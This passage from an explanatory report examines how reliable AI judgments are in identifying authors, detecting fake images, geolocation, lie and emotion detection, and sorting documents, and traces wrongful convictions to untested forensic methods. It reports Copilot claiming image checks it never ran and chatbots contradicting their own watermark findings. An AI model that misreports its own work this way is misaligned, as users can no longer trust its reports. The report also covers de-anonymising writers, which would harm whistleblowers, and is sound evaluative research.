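In the experiments on human authors, the models had no list of candidates, no samples of anyone's writing and no access to the web. The largest experiment used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so the models could not have memorised who wrote which review. Hal Daumé III, one of the paper's authors and a former programme co-chair of the conference, ran this experiment alone, with approval from a university ethics board. Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55.4% of the time, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (48.8%), Gemini 4 Argon (37.7%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (22.3%).

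The other large collections consisted of texts published after 22 September 2026.

| Texts | Number | Right name from Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55% |
| Papers on language technology (any co-author counts) | 120 | 46% |
| Stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32% |
| Reddit comments (username) | 1,258 | 31% |
| Public peer reviews | 1,559 | 21% |

These results are remarkable for a task with no list of candidates, but they do not show that the model can identify a writer by style alone, since a specialist's subject narrows the field considerably. Desai and colleagues tested Opus 5.5 on 34 papers. When they gave it five keywords and asked for two researchers who worked on the topic, it named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%. When it read the full text and had to say who wrote it, it reached 76%. The full text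 therefore adds a good deal, but much of the information is in the topic. In a dispute between two colleagues who work on the same thing, the topic does not help tell them apart.

### Why the model has to know the writer

Fable's accuracy on Reddit depended heavily on how much the person had written. It named the account behind 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts and comments in the same forum over twelve months, but only 2% of comments by users with none. For fiction, Fable named the right author for all 34 stories by writers whose books had at least 10,000 ratings on the website Goodreads, but for only 4% of stories by writers without a profile there.

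The researchers also gave models only a person's name or username and asked them to rate how familiar that person was. Fable named the reviewer of 76% of the ICML reviews by people it placed in the top category and of none by people it rated as unknown. Anyone tempted to rely on such a verdict can use the same question to rule it out. If a model rates the people who might have written a letter as unknown, its failure to name Ana is no evidence that she is innocent.

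The model may well name the wrong person. In the main experiment, Fable was told to give its best answer even when unsure, and it named someone for all but 6.9% of the documents. In a side experiment with 500 public reviews, the same prompt produced 442 names, 134 of them right. A plain question about who wrote the text produced 294 names, 128 of them right. Asking for a best guess therefore produced 148 more names but only six more correct ones.

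Repeating the question exposes some guesses but not all. Fable judged 1,240 Reddit comments five times each and gave the same answer every time for 404 of them. That answer was wrong for 94 of the 404 (23%).

Stated confidence is more informative. On the public texts, Fable gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right, compared with only about 7% of the rest. Fable was underconfident overall, with an average confidence of 17% and an accuracy of 27%. The 25% threshold does not indicate the same accuracy for other models. Among answers at or above it, Gemini 4 Argon was right 53% of the time and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 7%.

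Fable named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of its answers. That is a share of all answers, most of which were far less confident, so the error rate among answers with at least 80% confidence is higher. If 6% of answers were that confident, one in twenty of them would be wrong.

The 87% also may not apply to a dispute, because it depends on the mix of writers. Suppose the model has learned the styles of 350 of 1,000 writers. It confidently names the right person for 62% of those and the wrong person for 2%. For the other 650, it is never confidently right, but it confidently names the wrong person 4% of the time. These rates are invented, but they reproduce the study's totals. The table shows what happens if the 350 falls to 50 and nothing else changes.

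| | 350 of 1,000 writers known | 50 of 1,000 writers known |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 217 | 31 |
| Confident and wrong | 33 | 39 |
| Share of confident answers that are right | 87% | 44% |

The model is equally good in both columns but has fewer chances to be right in the second, just as a detector does when few essays are AI-written. Most workplaces and schools are probably closer to the second column, or beyond it. The study's Reddit comments were at least 200 words long and came largely from technical and academic forums, and its reviewers were mostly researchers who publish under their own names. In a dispute between famous novelists, though, the figure might be higher than 87%.

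A dispute also usually comes with suspects, and the study did not test whether a model can choose between 20 employees or confirm that one of them wrote a letter. Suppose one of the 20 has a popular blog about accounting and the rest have published nothing. The blogger may be the only one the model could name, and the model might name the blogger when given a letter about accounts, whoever wrote it. To find out, the company could give the model similar letters by the other 19 and count how often it names the blogger. That frequency is the denominator of the likelihood ratio, and without it nobody can say how strongly the model's answer suggests that the blogger wrote the letter.

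### Imitating someone else's style

A writer may also try to sound like someone else. In 2012 Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife, Debbie, on a cruise around the world, then sent emails in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too, but linguists saw that he put them in different grammatical positions.

*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) tested whether a chatbot would do this better. Zeng and Nini gave GPT-4o samples of a target's writing and told it to rewrite another person's text in the same style. The texts were emails, text messages and tweets, and the four kinds of prompt ranged from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and voted on them. Six verification methods then compared the results with the target's known writings.

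One of these methods, LambdaG, first replaces most nouns, verbs and other content words with grammatical labels, which removes much of the topic. It then calculates how probable the resulting sequence is under a model of the target's grammar and under models built from other people's texts. It compares these probabilities to produce a score, then uses cases with known answers to convert the score into a calibrated likelihood ratio.

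Most of the imitations failed. The ratios generally favoured a different author, and the elaborate prompts worked no better than the single-sentence prompt. One method, AdHominem, often gave inconclusive results. Two others, LUAR and STAR, rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people, probably because GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary than the people it imitated. Zeng and Nini suspect that these two methods were partly detecting AI text. If so, the methods might also reject a genuine email that its author had polished with a chatbot, a mistake this experiment could not reveal.

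The experiment covered only simple attempts made without feedback from the verification methods, and it did not test whether the imitations would fool the target's family. The results are reassuring about low-effort forgeries by an old model, but they provide little evidence of what a determined forger could do now.

Desai and colleagues tried something similar with Opus 5.5. It wrote comments in the style of 565 Reddit accounts, given only the username and the forum, and was then asked who wrote them. It named the imitated person for 45% of the 166 accounts that it knew well and had recognised from real comments, and for none of the 149 that it neither knew nor recognised. An imitation can therefore lead a model to name an innocent person, and people with many public writings are the easiest to frame this way. Because Opus was judging its own work, the test does not show whether the imitations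 would fool a linguist or a verification program.

### Harm from right and wrong names

Correctly identifying a writer can do as much harm as naming the wrong person. A researcher whose paper was rejected could retaliate against the reviewer, and an abusive former partner could find someone who posts under a pseudonym for safety. Desai and colleagues also mention risks to whistleblowers and activists. People at risk can do little to protect themselves, because deleting old posts does not remove what existing models have already learned from them. Rewriting a text with AI helps only partly, reducing Opus's accuracy on Reddit comments from 17% to 10%. The researchers told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publication and suggest that models refuse requests to identify writers more often.

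Better validity evidence would not remove this harm. If a model could identify whistleblowers with 99% accuracy, an employer would have good reason to believe its answer but would be no more justified in using it, and the greater accuracy would make the method more dangerous.

A person whom an AI system wrongly names as the author may never have heard of the text. A novelist accused of using AI can at least show drafts, but someone who did not write an anonymous letter has none, and the real author would also deny writing it. The accused is also likely to have written publicly about the same subject, which makes the accusation look plausible.

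Ignoring the less confident answers protects people who are wrongly named much better than it protects anonymous writers. At Fable's rates on the public texts, it would cut the number of wrong names per 1,000 answers from about 730 to 33. But 217 of the 270 correctly named writers, or 80%, would still lose their anonymity.

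## Judging images, faces, honesty and official categories

In about three years, chatbots went from scoring no better than chance to scoring almost perfectly on some tests of recognising AI-written prose. People also ask them to judge photographs, faces, excuses and paperwork. Success with prose is weak evidence that chatbots can judge any of these, because each judgment needs different information.

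### Is this photo real?

A user who asks whether a picture is real may want to know whether a camera took it, whether someone altered it later, or whether it shows what the caption claims. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, told Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, that a genuine video of a fire in Glasgow showed an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. An image file may carry traces of the software that generated it, but the picture itself seldom reveals when it was taken or who took it. A chatbot usually has to find an earlier copy to learn those details.

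CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) describes a test in which researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center gave seven chatbots ten news photographs and asked for the place, date and source of each. Only 14 of 280 answers got the place, date and photographer right. A reverse image search compares the colours and shapes of a picture with those in a database, but the chatbots mostly described the photo in words and searched for the description. A description such as "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits many photos, and one model mistook a house damaged by an earthquake in Morocco for a shelled one in Ukraine. Microsoft's Copilot listed metadata checks and image searches that it had not carried out, then placed a photo of the earthquake in Myanmar at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. GPT-5 did best, with just over a quarter of its answers fully right, partly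 because it sometimes seemed to run a real image search.

All ten photos were genuine, yet every model called at least one AI-generated. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photo of destruction in Gaza because its search had not found the picture in the news. The same test showed that its searches did not reliably find published photos, so this was not a good reason to reject it.

Later models made the opposite mistake with everyday pictures. For *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 real photos of the kind people submit in small disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. Six image generators each produced an imitation of every photo. Four models judged all 1,400 pictures, and 136 people without forensic training judged 20 each.

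| | Real photos called fake | Fakes recognised, all six generators | Fakes recognised, Gemini 3 Pro Image only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36% | 65% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 58% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 54% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 32% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 0% | 32% | 1% |

None of the 200 real photos was labeled fake, but the true false positive rate could still be up to about 1.5%. Even so, a "fake" label from one of these models is strong evidence that an image is fake, while a "real" label provides very little evidence that it is real. Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 50% chance that a customer generated a photo of a dented car with Gemini 3 Pro Image. Gemini 3 Flash labels 86% of such fakes and all real photos "real", so after a "real" label the insurer should still put the chance of a fake at 0.86/(0.86 + 1), or 46%.

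Asking more chatbots would help less than one might expect, because the four models often missed the same fakes. All four missed 39% of the fakes, compared with about 10% if their mistakes had been independent. One of these fakes showed burnt toast on a plate beside freshly diced tomatoes. A human participant objected that nobody would serve that, while GPT-5.1 cited the natural look of the lighting and textures as evidence that the image was real.

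The models' confidence was misleading too. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it rated its confidence at 5 out of 7, but 29% of the time when it chose 7. This is partly because six in every seven pictures were fake, and the model confidently called most of the fakes real. If most of the pictures had been real, the same tendency would have made its confidence look reliable.

Fakes contain traces that a model can use. *Beyond Generation* (Salamon, Franqueira and Li, 2026) tested six models on portraits. GPT-4o averaged 58% accuracy and GPT-5.2 averaged 79%, where guessing would give 50%. Portraits made by Gemini 3 were the hardest, and the six models together did no better than chance on them. When shown a real portrait beside one made by Gemini 3 and asked which was fake, GPT-5.2 chose correctly 80% of the time and Gemini 2.5 only 21%. Guessing would be right half the time, so Gemini 2.5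 must have detected some difference between the pictures and misinterpreted it.

Chatbots do no better with video. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, removed the visible watermarks from 20 videos generated by OpenAI's Sora and asked three chatbots two questions about each. Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated in 38 of 40 answers, ChatGPT in 37 and Gemini in 31. An OpenAI spokesperson told them that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated, but ChatGPT mentioned this limitation in 2.5% of its answers. The test included no real videos, so it did not measure how often the chatbots mistake real videos for AI-generated ones.

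Full Fact recorded 39 major chatbot errors during five months of routine fact-checking in 2026, many of them about images. Google objected that the charity had used outdated Gemini models. OpenAI objected that the charity had used a developer channel and had supplied links to posts instead of the image files. Full Fact's list does not include a count of correct answers, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate. None of these tests covers the strongest models of December 2026. Those models may do much better, as they did with prose, but image generators are also improving.

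### Reading a hidden mark

A watermark can identify a generated image without anyone having to judge how it looks. Google's SynthID changes the pixels in an invisible pattern that a detector can find. After Senator Mitch McConnell went to hospital in June 2026, a picture of him there spread online, and the watermark showed it was fake. According to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, the mark had survived screenshots and sharing across several platforms.

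A missing watermark is much weaker evidence than a detected one. Google's public detector, launched in October, recognises only images made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao (Novak, 2026, *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*). Someone can also weaken a watermark by having another image model lightly repaint the picture, as Salamon and colleagues did for one experiment.

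Finding an AI watermark does not show that a scene is invented either. In December a photo of Congressman Ro Khanna watching football with his father turned out to carry one. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) explains that someone had used AI to obscure parts of a real photo for the family's privacy. Full Fact (2026) found five images shared by politicians that Google's tool labelled "made or edited" with AI, although the people who had posted them denied it. Google then updated the tool. "Made or edited" covers both an invented event and a blurred family picture, so a viewer cannot tell from the label which one they are looking at.

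A chatbot can also misreport the detector's result. When The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini about a doctored photo the White House had posted, Gemini first reported finding Google's watermark but in a later test said the image was not made with Google's AI. Schenk (2026), in *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results*, describes similar contradictions about a single video. Running the detector directly is therefore more reliable than asking a chatbot what it found.

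### Where was it taken?

Chatbots are much better at locating photos, because street signs, plants and buildings often show where a photo was taken. *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, by the investigative group Bellingcat, describes 500 earlier trials in which one ChatGPT model clearly won, though Google's image search tool beat most of the other models. *GeoAgent* (2026) reports that GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3.0 Flash easily beat the best of six non-expert volunteers, who named the right country 47% of the time and the right city 4%. *GeoRC* (2026) found that even the best model gave worse explanations than champions of GeoGuessr, a game about locating photos.

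Confirming an exact location is harder. In *GeoContext*, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked five models whether a photo was taken within 150 metres of a stated place, as a delivery company might ask about a driver's photo. When the stated place was wrong, it was up to six kilometres from the true location. The table gives the results for two of the models, with likelihood ratios calculated from the rates.

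| | Gemini Flash | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted true claims | 93.5% | 47.2% |
| Accepted false claims | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| How much more probable a "yes" is if the claim is true | 2.7 times | 3.6 times |
| How much more probable a "no" is if the claim is false | 10 times | 1.6 times |

A "no" from Gemini Flash is good evidence against the driver, but one from Opus 5 is weak evidence because Opus also rejected more than half of the true claims.

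To separate skill from a habit of saying yes or no, Zhang and Wang calculate

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of true claims accepted, F is the share of false claims accepted, and z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that the model cannot tell true claims from false ones. When the false location was only 150 to 300 metres away, the best model reached 0.68. That is equivalent to being right 63% of the time on an even mix of claims, with no leaning toward either answer. Across all distances, 84% of wrong acceptances came with a stated confidence of at least 80%, although for Opus 5 the figure was only 10%.

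A user's guess can also distort the answer. In another experiment, the models had to name the place where a photo was taken. The prompt said "I took this photo near X", where X was up to six kilometres from the true location. When the photo held few clues, the typical answer was about as far from the true location as X was, which suggests that the models were mostly repeating the hint. Adding a warning that the user might be mistaken improved accuracy only for photos with enough clues.

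### Faces that the camera did not record

Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*, reports that both chatbots produced pictures when people asked them to restore a photo but attached none. Unmasking a face is a less extreme case, because the system invents only the hidden part of the face.

On January 7, 2026, an agent of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US immigration police, shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. The agent wore a mask in videos of the shooting. Users on X uploaded stills and asked Grok to remove the mask, and according to PolitiFact it filled in part of a face. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that the picture spread with the name Steve Grove. Angry strangers then attacked the Facebook page of Steven Grove, a gun shop owner in Missouri,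 and also targeted Steve Grove, the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. Neither man was involved in the shooting, and news organisations identified the agent as Jonathan Ross. Nobody has established where the wrong name came from, and it may not have come from Grok's picture, but an apparently clear photo probably made the rumour more convincing.

Sharpening a blurred face has the same problem. In 2020 researchers at Duke University published PULSE, a program that enlarges a portrait from 16 by 16 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024. Each original pixel becomes 4,096 new ones, and a vast number of faces would shrink to the same small picture. PULSE looks for a realistic face that shrinks to roughly the original pixels. When someone gave it a pixelated photo of Barack Obama, it returned a white man, and that face passed the program's check. The Duke team had warned that the program could not identify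 people.

A system can still help identify someone from a partly hidden face by comparing it with real photos. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested this in 2020 by adding digital masks to millions of pictures. The best face-recognition programs failed to match two photos of the same person about 0.3% of the time without masks and about 5% with them, so the eyes and forehead contain a good deal of information about identity. Filling in the hidden part with an invented mouth adds no such information and might make the comparison worse.

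### Faces that a database does contain

Face-recognition search converts each face into a list of numbers and ranks the stored photos by how close their numbers are. Unlike Grok's unmasking, it has measured error rates. In NIST's 2018 tests on a database of 26.6 million photos, the best program failed in 0.2% of searches for people who were in the database. A 2019 NIST study found that many programs wrongly matched people in some groups 10 to 100 times as often as people in others. In US police photos, for example, false matches were more common among Black and Asian people than among white people.

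These tests mostly used good photos, whereas police often start with a blurred still from a security camera. Larger databases also produce more false matches. If a program wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, a search of ten million strangers will produce about ten false matches. If the person the police want is not in the database, every match is false.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, and held him for 30 hours. They had run a face from grainy security footage through a facial recognition program, which listed Williams's old driving-licence photo as its ninth possible match. They then showed six photos to a security contractor who had seen the footage but not the theft, and the contractor picked Williams. The program had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the footage, so someone comparing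 photos with that footage was likely to pick him too. The contractor's choice therefore did not independently confirm the match. Evidence such as his location on the day of the theft would have been independent.

By January 2025, *The Washington Post* had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face-recognition matches. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit's police may no longer arrest someone based on a match alone, or on a match followed only by a photo line-up. Other police forces could adopt the same rule without waiting for more accurate software.

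### Is this person lying?

A chatbot can sometimes expose a false excuse by checking the facts, such as whether the trains were late. Judging honesty from wording, voice or expression is less reliable, because a true excuse and a practised lie can use the same words. The polygraph, which records bodily reactions during questioning, is an older attempt to solve this problem.

People do little better than chance at judging whether someone is lying. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined results from more than 24,000 people who had made such judgments. The judgments were correct 54% of the time, with people recognising 61% of true statements and 47% of lies.

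In 2023 Riccardo Loconte and colleagues trained a small language model on true and false statements about opinions, memories and plans. It classified new statements of the same kinds with about 80% accuracy. But when they trained it on two of the three kinds and tested it on the third, accuracy fell to around chance. The model had apparently learned features specific to the collections of statements it was trained on, which would not help it judge other statements, such as a colleague's excuse.

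General-purpose models did not do much better in a 2025 study by David Markowitz and Timothy Levine. The models judged interviews in which people denied cheating, some truthfully and some not. They recognised 86% of the lies but only 20% of the truths, so they labelled 80% of the honest denials as lies. The likelihood ratio of a "lying" verdict was therefore 0.86/0.80, or about 1.1, which means the verdict should hardly change anyone's mind about whether a person lied. Newer models may judge testimony better, and the same calculation would show whether they do.

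Even a lie detector that seems accurate can do harm through the way people use it. In a 2024 experiment by Alicia von Schenk and colleagues, a trained program classified 67% of statements correctly, clearly more than people did. Most participants who had the choice did not ask for its verdict. Those who did usually followed it, although about a third of its verdicts were wrong, and so made many more accusations than people normally do.

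The European Union funded a trial of iBorderCtrl, a border system in which an animated officer questioned travellers while software analysed their faces. The system was roughly 75% accurate in an early test with about 30 volunteers. In 2019 the journalist Ludovica Jona tried it at the Hungarian border and answered 16 questions honestly, but it classified four of her answers as false. If 1% of travellers lied and the system correctly classified 75% of liars and 75% of honest travellers, about 97% of the travellers it flagged would be honest.

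### What a face says about a feeling

Software that reads emotion from faces depends on a disputed scientific claim. Paul Ekman and other psychologists have argued since the 1960s that a few emotions, such as anger and fear, have the same typical expressions everywhere. In 2019 Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed more than a thousand studies and concluded that the link between expressions and emotions is too weak to infer a feeling from a face alone. On average, people scowled only about 30% of the time when they were angry, and they also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache.

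Alan Cowen and colleagues defended a more moderate form of the older view in 2021. They used software to analyse six million videos from 144 countries and found that certain expressions tend to occur in similar situations around the world, such as weddings or sports. Both results can be true, because an expression can be more common at weddings everywhere and still be a poor guide to what one guest feels. To judge how well a scowl indicates anger, researchers also need to know how often people scowl when they are not angry.

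Accuracy figures for emotion software are often misleading because the "correct" answers usually come from people who looked at the pictures and said which emotion they saw. A high score means the software's answers match what viewers would say, and viewers may be wrong or prejudiced. In 2018 Lauren Rhue ran official photos of 400 basketball players through two commercial programs, and both rated Black players as having more negative emotions than white players. One rated Black players as angrier even when their smiles were similar to those of white players.

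Microsoft stopped offering emotion recognition to the public in its face-analysis service in 2022, citing the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are. The European Union restricts emotion-recognition systems at work and in schools. A chatbot can describe a colleague in a photo as "scowling", which anyone can check, but it would need evidence from outside the photo to say that the colleague is "angry with you".

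### Grants, books and contracts

Whether a document falls under a rule depends on what the document contains and what the rule covers. When Justin Fox used ChatGPT to check humanities grants for DEI, it had too little information about either, because he supplied only short descriptions of the grants and never defined DEI.

A clearer rule does not help if the system has not read the document. In 2023 Iowa told schools to remove books that describe or depict a sex act. The Mason City school district took a list of frequently challenged books, asked ChatGPT whether each contained such a passage, and removed 19. The question gave only the title, so ChatGPT had to rely on what it had learned about the book in training. When *Popular Science* asked about the same books in different words, ChatGPT put only four in its most explicit category. Current models can take in a whole novel and quote the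 passage they rely on, which a librarian could quickly check.

In 2025, Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at DOGE, wrote a program that used a language model to mark Department of Veterans Affairs contracts as "munchable", meaning the department could do without them. The news organisation ProPublica found that the program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. The model also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands. Lavingia told ProPublica that nobody should run the code and simply follow its output.

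An agency that wants to sort documents this way can first test the method by writing down the definition, having two trained readers apply it separately to perhaps 200 documents, and comparing the model's answers with theirs. If the readers disagree about 40 of the 200, the definition does not settle those cases, and the agency needs to improve it before judging the model's answers on them.

Some official decisions also require a reasoned judgment. Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and its entrance exam has a multiple-choice test and a written judgment. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave the exam to GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish model, under the same conditions as the human candidates. The models could search a collection of legal texts. They did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice test, but none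 passed the written part. Their judgments contained invented material, wrong citations and weak arguments.

These models are now more than a year old, so their failing grades are weak evidence of what the best systems of December 2026 could do. The study's finding about AI grading has probably aged better. Karp and colleagues had prepared the system on five past exams, with good results, and also had language models grade the written answers. Those grades often differed from the official committee's. A court that tested an AI system by having another AI system mark its work could therefore seriously misjudge how well the system would do.

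### What would a reasonable person think?

Legal standards often refer to ordinary people. A judge may have to decide whether a driver took reasonable care, or what most customers would understand a contract clause to mean. In these cases the official category depends partly on what people think, so a survey can supply the ground truth.

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, argues that language models can estimate such judgments cheaply. Someone who asks a model to compare two versions of a case may get answers that the model has made consistent with each other, or that match what the asker seems to want. Arbel avoided this by giving each version to separate sessions that had no memory of the others, much as an experimenter assigns people to groups at random. Nearly 10,000 simulated decisions reproduced the main patterns of three published studies of human judgment. For example,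 when deciding whether someone was careless, both people and models gave more weight to whether the behaviour was customary than to the weighing of costs against benefits that legal textbooks stress. Both groups also considered hidden fees more enforceable than fair.

The models were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters, which limits how a court could use them. A model might correctly predict that smaller print misleads more customers, but if the case depends on whether most customers were misled, the court needs to know whether the share is 45% or 60%. Arbel recommends using the models as a reference, like a dictionary, and leaving the decision to the judge.

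Some judges have asked chatbots what words mean. In a 2024 insurance case, the US appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", and it answered yes. In a separate opinion that did not determine the outcome, Newsom described the exchange and suggested that models might help establish the ordinary meaning of words because they learn from so much ordinary writing.

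The linguist Brandon Waldon and colleagues object that a chatbot's answer is not a sample of how people use a word. It also depends on further training by a company with its own ideas of a good answer. In a 2025 study, Abhishek Purushothama, Waldon and others asked models whether insurance terms covered particular situations, and varied the form of the question. The answers changed widely and agreed only weakly to moderately with human participants' judgments.

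These results do not directly contradict Arbel's. A model can reproduce the average difference between two groups of cases and still be unreliable about a single word. It may also have matched published studies partly because its training text included discussions of them. A fairer test would use new questions, fix the prompt in advance and compare the model's answers with a fresh survey. Arbel hopes to save money on surveys, and cites an estimate of $65,000 for each one the US government runs. But a few dozen surveys on one type of question, such as how customers read hidden fees, could show how far to trust the model on the many similar questions that nobody can afford to survey.

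## Untested forensic methods and the record of wrongful convictions

Comparing a language model's answers with a few dozen surveys is a modest precaution. American crime laboratories used several of their methods for most of the twentieth century without a comparable check. Lawyers and researchers have since documented many cases in which those methods helped convict innocent people.

### How a technique became routine

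DNA profiling grew out of university research in genetics, which already had ways to estimate how often unrelated people share a genetic marker. Most older techniques came from police work. Investigators who needed to connect a hair or a burn pattern with a suspect tried a comparison that seemed sensible and reused it in later cases. Once a court accepted the result, other investigators adopted the technique.

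Trainees learned hair comparison from experienced examiners and qualified by reaching the same conclusions as their teachers about the same samples. That agreement shows that two people apply the same standard, but not that the standard is right. The FBI taught its approach to hundreds of state and local hair examiners, so a mistaken habit in one laboratory could spread across the country.

Casework gave examiners little chance to discover their mistakes. If an examiner testified that a hair came from the defendant and the jury convicted, the examiner could take the verdict as confirmation, even though the testimony had helped produce it. David Grann reported in *The New Yorker* in 2009 that Manuel Vasquez, a Texas fire investigator, had by his own estimate investigated 1,200 to 1,500 fires and thought nearly all of them were arson. Unless an unusually large number of those fires really were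 arson, Vasquez had rarely found out when he was wrong.

Professional rules could also push examiners to claim certainty. In 1979 the International Association for Identification, the main professional body for fingerprint examiners, barred its members from testifying that a print was "possibly" or "probably" someone's. An examiner with a fairly good match therefore had to testify that it was certain or make no identification. The association dropped the rule in 2010.

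### Hair under the microscope

An examiner compares a hair from the crime scene with one from the suspect side by side under a microscope, looking at features such as colour, thickness and pigment distribution. Clear differences can help rule a suspect out. A similarity is harder to interpret because its weight depends on how often other people's hair looks just as similar. Research has not established how often that happens, according to ABA Journal's *Flawed FBI hair testimony was widespread in criminal cases before 2000*. The examiners were like a linguist who finds "alot" in both Ana's emails and an anonymous letter but has never looked at anyone else's emails.

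Many examiners gave strong opinions anyway. Wisconsin Watch (2017) explains that some told juries a hair came from one particular person, and others attached a probability to the match without data to support it. Some also cited the thousands of hairs they had compared as evidence that they would hardly ever confuse two people. At the murder trial of Santae Tribble in Washington, the jury heard that there was "one chance in 10 million" that the hairs were someone else's. The Daily Beast reports that a court overturned the conviction in 2012, nearly 30 years later, and that DNA testing showed one of the hairs came from a dog.

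Tribble was one of three men whose exonerations led the FBI and the Justice Department to review old cases, mostly from before 2000, when DNA analysis of hair became routine at the FBI. According to the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project*, the government identified nearly 3,000 cases in which FBI examiners had written reports or testified about hair. The first results came out in April 2015. According to the Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony in at least 90% of Microscopic Hair Analysis Cases*, reviewers had by then read testimony from 268 trials in which an examiner's evidence counted against the defendant, and found erroneous statements in 257 (96%). At least 35 of the defendants had been sentenced to death, and 33 of those trials contained errors. Nine of these defendants had already been executed.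 The errors were widespread, coming from 26 of the 28 examiners.

The 96% is the share of trials in which an examiner claimed more than the science supported, not the share of hairs that came from someone else. Many of the defendants may have been guilty, and the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette pointed out that there may have been other evidence against them. In 2002 two FBI scientists had published a better measure of how often the matches were wrong. They ran DNA tests on hairs that examiners had already compared under the microscope, and found that 9 of the 80 hairs the examiners had linked to a person came from someone else. A method that is wrong in about one match in nine can still help detectives choose between leads, but it cannot justify a claim of one chance in 10 million.

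### Bite marks

A bite-mark examiner compares an injury on a victim's skin with a mould of a suspect's teeth. Dentists have long identified bodies from dental records, which works well because the records show fillings, crowns and the positions of all the teeth. A bite usually leaves an impression of only the edges of a few front teeth, and the skin it is left on stretches, swells and heals.

In 1992 an Arizona jury convicted Ray Krone of murdering a bartender, largely because an expert had matched Krone's crooked teeth to marks on the victim's body. The judge sentenced him to death. Krone won a retrial, but a second jury also convicted him, on much the same evidence. In 2002 DNA from the victim's clothing matched another man, and Arizona released Krone.

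Such cases prompted researchers to examine the method. In 2015 Adam Freeman and Iain Pretty showed certified examiners photographs of 100 injuries and first asked whether each one contained enough evidence to say whether it was a human bite. The examiners were unanimous on only four, and they had not yet been asked to compare any injury with a suspect's teeth.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft review of the technique in October 2022 and the final version in March 2023. *Bitemark Analysis*, by Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues, examined the assumptions behind a match. According to Forensic Resources, a website for defence lawyers, the review found a lack of support for all three main assumptions: that each person's front teeth are unique, that skin reproduces this uniqueness accurately, and that examiners can capture and interpret the details. Even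 unique teeth would be of little use for identification if skin distorted the pattern.

After the review, a NIST-supported committee stopped developing standards for recognising, comparing and identifying bite marks, according to the blog post *Is "Bitemark Analysis" Better than "Bitemark Comparisons"?* (2023). Overturning past convictions takes longer. Sheila Denton went to prison in Georgia for a 2004 murder. In 2020 a judge granted her a new trial because the bite-mark testimony would not meet current standards, and without it the prosecution would have had only one witness, of doubtful credibility. She left prison that April after 15 years, but the state did not drop the charges until September 2026, according to the Innocence Project's *After 21 Years, Sheila Denton Is Exonerated in 2004 Murder*. The organisation attributes at least 40 wrongful convictions and indictments to bite-mark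 evidence.

### Signs of arson

Fire investigators used to infer arson from the marks a fire left behind. They believed that a web of fine cracks in window glass, called crazing, meant the fire had heated up unusually fast, probably because someone had poured petrol. They also believed that irregular burn marks on a floor showed where the liquid had run. Both ideas sound reasonable, and investigators passed them on for decades.

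Researchers can stage a house fire, unlike a bite on a murder victim, so they can know in advance how it started. In 1990 a fire on Lime Street in Jacksonville, Florida, killed six people. Gerald Lewis, who had escaped, said that a child had set a sofa alight, but investigators had found burn marks that seemed to show someone had poured a flammable liquid. Experts working for the prosecution furnished a similar condemned house nearby in the same way and lit its sofa. Within about five minutes the room reached flashover, the point at which heat ignites nearly everything in a room. The fire left similar marks on the floor, although nobody had poured anything. The prosecutors dropped the case.

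John Lentini, who had worked on the Lime Street experiment, and two colleagues tested the belief about glass after a 1991 wildfire in Oakland, California. They inspected 50 of the burnt houses and found crazed glass in 12. In the laboratory, fast heating did not craze glass, but spraying hot glass with water did. Water sprayed by firefighters probably caused the cracks that investigators had treated as a sign of arson.

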